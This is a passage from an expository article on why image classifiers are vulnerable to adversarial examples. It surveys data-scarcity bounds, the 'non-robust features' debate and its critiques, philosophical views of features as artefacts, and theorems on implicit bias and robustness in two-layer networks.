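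Schmidt and colleagues proved that no training method can avoid this cost. When the noise grows in proportion to the fourth root of the number of dimensions d, a single example is still enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For a fixed ε of up to 1/4, the number of examples N needed for robust accuracy satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; N \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

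where c and c′ are constants. With 100 times as many dimensions, robust learning takes roughly 10 times as many examples, while ordinary learning still takes one.

In the proof, the attacker makes the best estimate of the centre that the examples allow, then subtracts it from points in class A and adds it to points in class B. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has only those examples, so no classifier trained on them can do better than guessing. With few examples, the estimate is small enough to fit within the permitted change. The same perturbation works against every classifier trained on those examples, which would explain transfer in this model.

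The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1, so a classifier can round each one to the nearer value before using it. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, even under attack. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to networks trained on them greatly reduced the number of examples they needed to become robust. On CIFAR-10, where colours vary continuously, the step made no significant difference.

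Experiments with real images support the broader claim. As Schmidt and colleagues added training images from a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did. Bartoldson and colleagues also used far more images to train their much more robust CIFAR-10 network, but they used far more computation too.

A shortage of data explains the spheres less convincingly, since the ReLU network still had nearby errors after 50 million examples. In the Gaussian model, the lower limit on the number of examples needed applies only to a method that has to work for most possible centres. Schmidt and colleagues note that real images may contain less noise than their model does, and that a method built on the right assumptions about images could learn from fewer examples.

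## A classifier trained on wrongly labelled images: the explanation from predictive patterns in the data

The explanations from geometry and limited data treat adversarial examples as errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that networks often respond to faint patterns that help to identify the class, but that people overlook and a small perturbation can reverse. In their main experiment, a network trained only on images whose labels looked wrong to people still learned to classify ordinary images.

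### Patterns that a small change can reverse

In an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Andrew Ilyas gave the example of a floppy ear, which still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels. A very faint pattern could also indicate the class, but small changes can hide it or turn it into the pattern of another class.

The paper defines these ideas for two classes, with a label y of 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

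$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

where E is the average over images and their labels. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. It is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted perturbations and inf takes the lowest value an attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even with γ = 0, so an attacker can reverse its average relationship with the class.

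Suppose that dogs and cats differ in just two measurements, which vary independently within each class. Ear shape averages 1 in dogs and −1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages 0.1 in dogs and −0.1 in cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If an attacker can move an image by an L2 distance of 0.2, the two formulas give:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
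|---|---|---|
| Ear shape | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Texture | 0.89 | −0.89 |

The texture is more useful than the ears, but it is non-robust. If both measurements follow normal distributions, the most accurate classifier adds the ear measurement to 40 times the texture measurement and predicts "dog" when the total is positive. It is right 98.7% of the time without an attack but only 9% under attack. A classifier that uses only the ear measurement is right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% under attack. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy without an attack, so it favours the classifier that uses both measurements.

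A classifier could ignore the direction that tilted Tanay and Griffin's boundary without losing accuracy, but ignoring the texture here lowers accuracy by more than 14 percentage points. This would explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. It might also explain why robust learning takes more examples, since a robust network can use less of the information in each image.

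### Training on the wrong labels

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took these steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It classified 95.3% of test images correctly.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to make the network assign the image to it. The attack took 100 steps, with a maximum L2 distance of 0.5.
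3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. A picture that anyone would recognise as a cat might now have the label "deer".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

When they picked the target classes at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine classes, it was 87.9% accurate. (That figure is harder to judge, because 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in this version are dogs. Unless the researchers evened out the numbers, always answering "dog" would score about 58%.)

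They also ran a stricter version, in which they changed every image's label to the next class on the list, so that all cats became "deer" and all deer became "dogs". The visible features were misleading, because a network that learned them would classify an ordinary cat as a deer. The new network was still 43.7% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test images with their original labels. When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way, it was only 16.2% accurate. It had apparently relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible features.

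The two measurements show how this can happen. To turn a dog into a "cat", the attacker lowers the texture by 0.2 and leaves the ears almost unchanged. The "cats" in the new training set therefore have the ears of dogs and the texture of cats. The best classifier for this set counts floppy ears as evidence against a dog, but it gives the texture 40 times as much weight as the ears. On ordinary animals, the texture usually determines the answer, and the classifier is correct about 91% of the time.

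As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network. Such a network should make little use of non-robust features, so attacking it should insert few of them. In the systematic version, the new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and it agreed with 65.5% of the shifted labels. It had learned, as a person would from the same images, to label things that look like cats as deer.

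The networks trained on perturbations from the ordinary network also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. They were 55% accurate after random relabelling and 44% after systematic relabelling. The patterns are therefore unlikely to be specific to one test set.

### Keeping only the robust features

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a different image at random and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output. They then gave the adjusted image the original's label. Anything left over from the random image should be useless for predicting that label, so the new dataset should mostly contain features that the robust network uses.

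They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. For comparison, they built a second dataset by the same method from an ordinary network:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
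| Ordinary, on images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made a network much more robust, as one would expect if non-robust features in the images cause the vulnerability. But the new network was far less robust than the adversarially trained one. The method also still requires adversarial training, because the researchers needed an adversarially trained network to build the images.

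### Why the explanation points to the data

If faint patterns in the data predict the class, separate networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same ones. A perturbation that fools one network by reversing such a pattern should then fool the others too. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues' adversarial digits transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. It would also explain why examples made for an ordinary network barely fooled Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one, which presumably relied less on these patterns.

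Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the systematically relabelled images, made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five designs are not many, but the explanation had predicted this relationship.

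The relabelling results are also evidence against overfitting as the whole explanation, because accidental patterns in one training set would not help a new network classify images that neither network had seen. In the companion experiment, ordinary training on altered images produced a fairly robust network, which suggests that ordinary training alone is not to blame either. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability largely reflects human expectations, since people expect a network to rely on ears even when a texture predicts the label equally well.

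Oscar Deniz, a computer scientist at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, disagreed in the same *Communications of the ACM* article and attributed the problem to current forms of machine learning. The two positions are closer than they seem, because in the example with ears and texture, the data make the texture useful and the training objective determines how much weight it gets.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

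In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments without a failed attempt. Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh were both sceptical at first, and each independently rebuilt the relabelling experiment.

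Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went on to construct adversarial examples for which the experiment fails. He trained ten extra networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from different random starting weights. His attack then searched for a perturbed image x that minimised

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

where f is the network under attack, t the target class, f_i the extra networks and y the correct class. The first term rewards fooling f, and the second rewards leaving the other ten networks correct. With a permitted change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he compared this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent. He tested transfer on a freshly trained network that was not one of the ten, and then repeated the systematic relabelling experiment:

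| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a fresh network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the examples, correct labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after training on the examples, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran calls his examples bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network rather than patterns in the data. Suppose the dog classifier also gave a large weight to a third measurement that has nothing to do with dogs or cats. An attacker could change its answer by altering that measurement. A new network trained on the altered examples would learn that floppy ears mean "cat" and that the third measurement matters, neither of which would help it classify ordinary animals.

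Nakkiran also showed that networks can be vulnerable even when the data have no fragile patterns. His images were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand a change of 0.9 to every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of their labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. The experiment closely resembles Tanay and Griffin's with black and white images, and supports their view that overfitting can cause adversarial examples.

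The original researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). They had meant to claim only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so networks would still be vulnerable if all the bugs were removed. They also argued that Nakkiran's result strengthened their account of transfer, because his examples did not transfer and a new network learned nothing from them. When they added his dataset to their comparison of five network designs, it fitted the trend.

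This reply seems right about transfer, but it leaves a claim considerably weaker than the one in the paper's title. Nakkiran's results also cast some doubt on how strongly networks prefer non-robust features. In the original experiment, the new network agreed with the correct labels much more often than with the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's version with an ordinary attack limited to 8/255, it agreed more often with the shifted labels. With an L2 limit of 2.5, the rates were close, at 33.2% for the correct labels and 27.3% for the shifted ones.

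### Leaks, mixtures and copied knowledge

Another possible explanation was that the new network had learned from visible features. An attack that pushes an image towards "cat" might also make its ears very slightly more catlike. When the labels are random, even a slight shift can be enough to learn from, because nothing else about the ears predicts the label. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier on the relabelled images using only ten provably robust features. When trained on the randomly relabelled images, it was 23.5% accurate on ordinary test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing. When trained on the systematically relabelled images, it was only 6.81% accurate. The systematic version is therefore better evidence for non-robust features, although the new network trained on it was less accurate.

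Nakkiran called the formal definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every dataset has some. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed how this can happen by mixing a robust and useful feature, such as ear shape, with a useless one that tiny changes to the image can alter a lot. The mixture counts as useful because it still predicts the class to some extent, and as non-robust because an attacker can reverse its prediction, even though all its information about the class comes from ear shape. Goh contrasted such mixtures with ensembles, which combine many weak, fragile features into one useful feature and are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

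Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows such mixtures, but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part. After systematic relabelling, a new network would therefore learn to connect the ears with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. They agreed that a better definition of a feature was still needed.

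Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a CIFAR-10 network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. He labelled these images, unaltered, with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained on them was 49.7% accurate on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, he used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A network trained on these pictures classified 91.04% of handwritten digits correctly.

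Wallace regarded all these results as distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own view, since the new network could learn only features that were already useful. They added that Nakkiran's examples were also labelled with a trained network's wrong outputs, yet networks trained on them learned nothing useful.

The experiments also differ in how the labels were chosen. Wallace's labels were a network's own mistakes, which can reflect visible features, such as a green background that makes a horse look like a frog. In the relabelling experiment, the target classes were random or followed a fixed list, so information about what the first network had learned could only have come from the perturbations.

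Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, also writing in Distill, considered non-robust features a special case of a familiar problem, that networks rely on superficial correlations that fail when conditions change. They cited networks that correctly classified half of ImageNet's test photographs when shown only their fine detail, which looks plain grey to people. Those images contained no adversarial perturbations, so the result is more direct evidence that photographs contain predictive patterns people miss.

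### Later tests

If both bugs and features exist, it matters how common each is. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) first repeated the main experiments on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with systematic relabelling, but only 11.3% and 7.8% respectively with examples made by Nakkiran's method.

They then attacked a network and showed each successful adversarial example to four others of the same design. If the four responded to the perturbed image almost as they did to the original, Crawford and colleagues counted it as a bug. If their answers changed about as much as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, they counted it as using a feature. With a cut-off at a tenth of that change, the share of bugs depended heavily on the size of the perturbation:

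| Permitted change | Share of successful examples below the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Bugs seem to account for most of the smallest perturbations that fool a network, while features seem to account for nearly all of those at the usual limit of 8/255. The researchers expect a continuous range between bugs and features, so the boundary is partly a matter of definition. Four networks of the same design might also share a quirk, which this method would count as a feature.

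A further experiment suggests that bugs and features have different causes. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L2 distance needed to alter a feature stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that distance to 1.61.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should count as useful. They argued that a useful feature should help under several kinds of training, not just training on labelled images. They rebuilt the two datasets from the companion experiment and trained networks on them without labels, for example to fill in hidden parts of an image or remove noise from it. They then measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network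 had learned, and compared the results with those for a network trained the same way on ordinary images.

Across four kinds of training, the robust CIFAR-10 images gave at worst 79.1% of the accuracy obtained from ordinary images, and the non-robust images gave at worst 30.7%. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even networks with the same design. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

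This shows that the features are less general than ears or wings, but not that they are absent from the data. Training a network to fill in missing parts of a picture does little to make it preserve a faint texture, however well that texture predicts the label. Li and colleagues also did not repeat the relabelling experiment, which provides the best evidence for non-robust features.

Their results are more damaging for the companion experiment. A network trained on the robust images was only 12.37% accurate under a stronger set of attacks with a permitted change of 4/255. Crawford and colleagues likewise measured 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the remaining errors involved non-robust features, although the researchers had expected mostly bugs. Ordinary training had apparently found new fragile patterns in images meant to contain only robust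 ones. Crawford and colleagues infer that features depend on how a network processes the images as well as on the dataset.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, reproduced the relabelling result on five sets of small medical images. Networks trained on the relabelled images reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. The target classes were random, so some of this accuracy could come from the leakage that Goh measured.

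Mouton and colleagues also tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on images with blur, noise and other defects. The ordinary network scored higher than the adversarially trained one on clean tissue slides (88.55% against 76.08%) but lower on degraded slides (24.89% against 45.78%). The patterns that help on clean images may therefore help little at a hospital with a different scanner, though the researchers tested only artificial defects.

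### Real patterns or artefacts

Even if non-robust features predict the class, it isn't clear what they are. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that they could be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the thing it measures. He argued that researchers had overlooked this possibility because they had been choosing only between random noise and real patterns in the world.

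A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This Doppler effect can mislead a listener about the horn, but someone who understands it can use it to measure the train's speed. Buckner also gives an example from mathematics. When you add smooth waves together to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the total overshoots just beside the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot gives the wrong value for the signal there, but it reliably shows where the jump is.

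An artefact can therefore be predictive, so the relabelling experiment doesn't settle what the features are. It makes pure noise unlikely, but the other two explanations would both fit the result. Gorton and Lewis explain the same experiment by superposition, the overlap of features inside a network.

People also can't tell whether a pattern is real just by asking whether it looks natural. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, compared with three in most people, and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to us. Buckner connects this to a puzzle posed by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Until that time, every green emerald is also grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally. One answer, from W. V. Quine, is that evolution has given people a preference for features that proved reliable.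 Neural networks don't share that history, so they could find reliable features that people have never needed, although people can sometimes guess which wrong label a network will choose.

Buckner recommends classifying non-robust features into types and finding out which conditions produce each type. Researchers did this with the checkerboard patterns that some image-generating networks used to leave in their pictures, tracing them to a particular processing step and reducing them by changing that step. If a non-robust feature disappeared when designers changed one part of a network but kept the data the same, that would be good evidence that the feature was an artefact.

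He also recommends triangulation, or looking for the same feature with many different methods. Transfer between network designs is some evidence of a real pattern, and the poor transfer that Li and colleagues found between kinds of training is some evidence against one. But agreement is convincing only if the methods differ in the relevant way, because methods that share a flaw can produce the same false pattern.

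Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Natural Jammers* that the features can't be separated from the way a network processes a whole image. Among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs, they found 2,140 that an ordinary network got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. Removing the fine detail from these photographs corrected the ordinary network's answer in up to 31.8% of cases, but transplanting that detail into other photographs produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time.

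Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from the group, but others replaced them, so the group stayed almost the same size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem arises from the network and data in combination, which is roughly how Buckner describes an artefact. However, any two networks will disagree about some photographs, and small changes will often reverse a close decision, so some of these cases may not involve non-robust features.

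The clearest evidence that a pattern is real would be a way to measure it without a neural network. A network can't create information about the class that an image lacks, so even an artefact must depend on some property of the photograph. If researchers could describe that property directly, for instance as a texture of fur or a trace of the camera, they could check whether it predicts the class in newly collected photographs and whether small perturbations reverse it. Goh's ensembles, which are simple weighted sums of pixels, are a modest start, but they came from the task of telling trucks from frogs.

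## Two-layer networks studied by proof: explanations from architecture and training

Experiments on image networks can't easily separate the effect of the photographs from the effect of the network's design and training. Theorists try to do this by studying networks simple enough to prove theorems about. Most have two layers: a row of neurons, and a weighted sum of their outputs whose sign gives the class. Theorists also choose the data, so they can make sure a robust classifier exists. If the network is still easy to fool, something about its design or training must be responsible. The theorems about spheres and cubes can't show this, because they apply to every classifier.

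### Networks that nobody has trained

A network's weights start out as random numbers. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that adversarial examples already exist at that stage. Their networks use ReLU neurons, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. For almost any random weights and any given input x with d numbers, an attacker who follows the gradient can reverse the network's answer with a perturbation of L2 norm roughly

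$$\|\delta\| \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, its L2 distance from zero. Leaving aside constants and slowly growing factors, this is 1.8% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph.

That attack takes many tiny steps. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough in two-layer networks, including ReLU networks with many more neurons than inputs. Suppose each of the input's d numbers is about 1 in size, so the input's length is about √d. With the usual scale of random weights, the output and the length of its gradient are both about 1 in size. If the gradient stays nearly constant along the way, a step of length 1 along it can therefore change the output by about 1, which is enough to reverse its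 sign.

The gradient stays nearly constant because a neuron's random weights are almost perpendicular to the step. A step of length 1 changes a typical neuron's input by only about 1/√d, so few neurons switch on or off. With d = 3,072 inputs, fewer than 1% do. The network is almost linear over distances much shorter than √d, although it may be complicated over longer ones. Bubeck and colleagues regard this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

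*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extended it to other activation functions. Image networks usually have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that one gradient step of about the same relative size succeeds with at least 95% probability in random convolutional networks. Their proof requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen much, and smooth activation functions, so it doesn't cover ReLU. They also note that the distance can't be much shorter, because even a linear classifier with random weights usually withstands perturbations much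 smaller than ‖x‖/√d.

These theorems show that networks are fragile before training, when their answers mean nothing. Training might move the decision boundary away from the data. Daniely and Schacham did a small experiment on trained networks with two to eight layers that distinguished odd digits from even ones. They scaled each image x so that its length was ‖x‖ = √d = 28. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This is consistent with the formula, but an experiment with only one image size can't show how the distance depends on d.

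### Which solution training chooses

A network with many weights can usually fit its training examples in many ways. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others. Researchers have mostly studied it to explain why networks do well on new data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) showed that the same tendency can lead to fragile networks.

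Their proof builds on an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing. Their direction, however, settles on a solution to this problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, f_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i$$

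Here θ stands for all the weights, f is the network's score and the label y is 1 or −1. Training thus prefers the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, it reaches a stationary point, where small adjustments bring no immediate improvement, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.)

With the same score, smaller weights make a linear classifier more robust, but Vardi and colleagues give an example in which this fails for two layers. Suppose there are 10,000 training inputs with 10,000 numbers each. The first input has 100 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the second has 100 in the second position, and so on. Half of the inputs belong to each class. Each input has its own neuron, which looks only at that input's position and adds to the score for one class or subtracts from it for the other. Two such networks fit the data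 equally well:

| Weight on the neuron's position | Constant | Output for its own input | Smallest perturbation that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

The constant of −1 in the first network keeps all the other neurons well below the point of switching on, while in the second network they are exactly at that point. An attacker can therefore raise the 5,000 positions belonging to the other class by slightly more than 0.02 each. Each of those neurons then outputs about 0.0002, and together they outweigh the correct neuron's output of 1. The second network is still the better solution to the problem above because its weights are smaller.

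Vardi and colleagues proved that if the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and few enough relative to d, every solution training can converge to is fragile, however many neurons the network has. A single perturbation, added to inputs of one class and subtracted from those of the other, changes the network's classification of every training example. In experiments with much larger training sets, it still did so for at least 92% of them, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. But these experiments used random labels and continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, long after training would normally stop.

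### A network that averages its clusters

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies to the training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended it to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, with centres that are far apart and nearly perpendicular. A simple two-layer network can classify these data robustly, but gradient flow leads to a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly and yet is easy to fool, whatever its width.

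The perturbation in their proof depends only on the cluster centres. It therefore fools every network that training might produce, which explains transfer for this kind of data. As in the concentric circles experiment, a nearest-neighbour classifier is much more robust when the clusters are tight, so the data do not require the boundary to be close to the examples.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, worked out what such a network computes. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 in each class, and each input has 10,000 numbers. The centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀ are exactly perpendicular, and each has length √d, which is 100. A network can add up how well an input matches all the centres of class A and subtract how well it matches those of class B:

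$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{d}\left(\sum_{j \in A} \mu_j \cdot x \;-\; \sum_{j \in B} \mu_j \cdot x\right)$$

At the centre of a class A cluster, the score is 1 because that cluster contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. Inputs are scattered randomly around their centres, but this typically shifts the score by only about 0.1, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

An attacker can push against all 100 centres at once. The gradient is a sum of 100 perpendicular vectors, each 0.01 long, so its length is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Moving the input by 10 therefore brings the score from 1 down to 0. In general, the distance needed is √(d/k).

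A network can also give each cluster its own neuron, with a negative constant that keeps the neuron off for inputs from other clusters. Only one neuron is active near any input, so pushing the input against the other 99 centres has no effect until the push is large enough to switch on their neurons. This network withstands perturbations of order √d, which makes it √k times as robust as the averaging network, up to constant factors, or 10 times for 100 clusters.

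Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns the averages. Each input is labeled only as class A or B, so the network can fit the labels without distinguishing the clusters within a class. The proof requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰, or 10²⁰ for 100 clusters, so the example above only illustrates the scaling. But this requirement is probably much stricter than necessary, because a network with 3,072 inputs trained on 10 clusters also learned the averages.

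They then changed the labels. When the network is trained to predict the exact cluster, gradient descent gives each cluster its own neurons. Combining its cluster predictions into the original two classes produces a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. The finer labels don't guarantee this by themselves, since Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that identifies nearly every cluster correctly. Here, the implicit bias of gradient descent favors the robust network over the fragile one.

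The same change had some effect on real images. Li and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet18, a standard image network, to distinguish the two groups and another to distinguish the original ten classes. When both classified images by group, the network trained on ten classes was more robust. The same happened with digits grouped into odd and even.

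### How many weights a smooth fit needs

Mądry and colleagues had found that small networks could not learn to resist attacks at all. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general theorem about size, which they called a law of robustness. It concerns the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a network's output can change per unit of distance moved by the input. If a network with p weights fits n noisy training examples with d numbers each, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

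$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network typically needs only about n weights to fit n labels, but with that few weights, L is at least about √d. Keeping L fixed takes about nd weights. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, that would be about 154 million weights instead of 50,000. The number actually needed could be much lower, because images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixel values.

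The theorem makes three main assumptions:

1. The labels contain noise that nobody could predict from the inputs, and the network fits the training labels more closely than this noise would allow on new data.
2. The inputs come from a distribution, or a mixture of distributions, with a strong form of concentration of measure, called isoperimetry. Any smooth function is then nearly constant over most inputs from each distribution.
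3. The weights are not astronomically large, and a slight change to them changes the network's output only slightly.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. Because a smooth function is nearly constant over most inputs, it is unlikely to fit the noise in the labels. For n examples, the chance that it does is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

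The law sets a minimum size but does not guarantee that larger networks will be robust. Frei and colleagues' networks remain fragile at any width, even when they have enough neurons for a robust solution. The law also does not explain why these networks are fragile, because the labels in their data contain no noise. L measures the steepest slope anywhere, so a network could have a large L without being easy to fool near ordinary images.

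### When training finds a robust network

Other changes to the network or its training can reverse the bias towards fragile solutions. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels but modified the ReLU. Their version raises a neuron's positive input to a power p, such as 3, and divides the result by the (p − 1)th power of the length of the neuron's weight vector.

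This matters early in training if the weights start very small, because the neurons then turn towards particular directions before they grow. With ordinary ReLU, all the examples that activate a neuron pull on its direction equally, so it turns towards the average of a class. With a power of 3, the pull depends on the square of the cosine of the angle between the example and the neuron's weights. An example at 80 degrees then has only 3% of the pull of a perfectly aligned one, and the neuron tends to turn towards the nearest cluster.

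Min and Vidal proved that a network whose neurons align with individual clusters withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71 times the length of a cluster centre. With centres of length 100, that is 71, compared with 10 for the averaging network. No classifier can do much better, because 71 is half the distance between two centres. They conjectured, but did not prove, that gradient flow reaches this network, and supported the conjecture with a theorem about the early phase of training and with experiments on 10 clusters.

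Min and Vidal also trained networks to distinguish odd digits from even ones. Powers above 1 made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate, but the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the new activation function helped for a reason other than the one in the theory. They suggest that it preserves more of the variety within each class.

Even ordinary ReLU can lead to the most robust solution when the data are simple enough. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two neurons and two training inputs, −1 in one class and 1 in the other. The most robust boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and gradient descent approach it once they classify the two inputs correctly. For almost all starting weights, however, the remaining error in gradient descent shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t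 after t steps, so halving the error left after a million steps requires about a trillion.

Adversarial training changes the solution more directly. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses it for linear classifiers. One example has two training inputs in the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attacker who can change each number by up to 0.25. Ordinary training leads the classifier to weight the first number twice as heavily as the second. But the attacker can reduce the second number of the first input to zero, so under adversarial training the classifier gradually learns to rely only on the first number.

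Feng and Paudice proved that adversarial training with any constant step size converges to the most robust direction if a linear classifier can withstand the attack on every training example. In this example, the error in the direction after t steps is about ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still 0.15 after a billion steps. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses gradient flow on an adversarial loss for a simplified transformer in which only the last layer is trained.

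These results are consistent with the proofs of fragility because the settings differ. For a linear classifier, and for the two points at −1 and 1, small weights go together with a distant boundary. This doesn't hold for a ReLU network with many clusters in each class, which can fit the labels with smaller weights by averaging the clusters than by separating them. Finer labels and a different activation function make the network separate the clusters, while adversarial training makes robustness part of the objective.

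### How far the proofs reach

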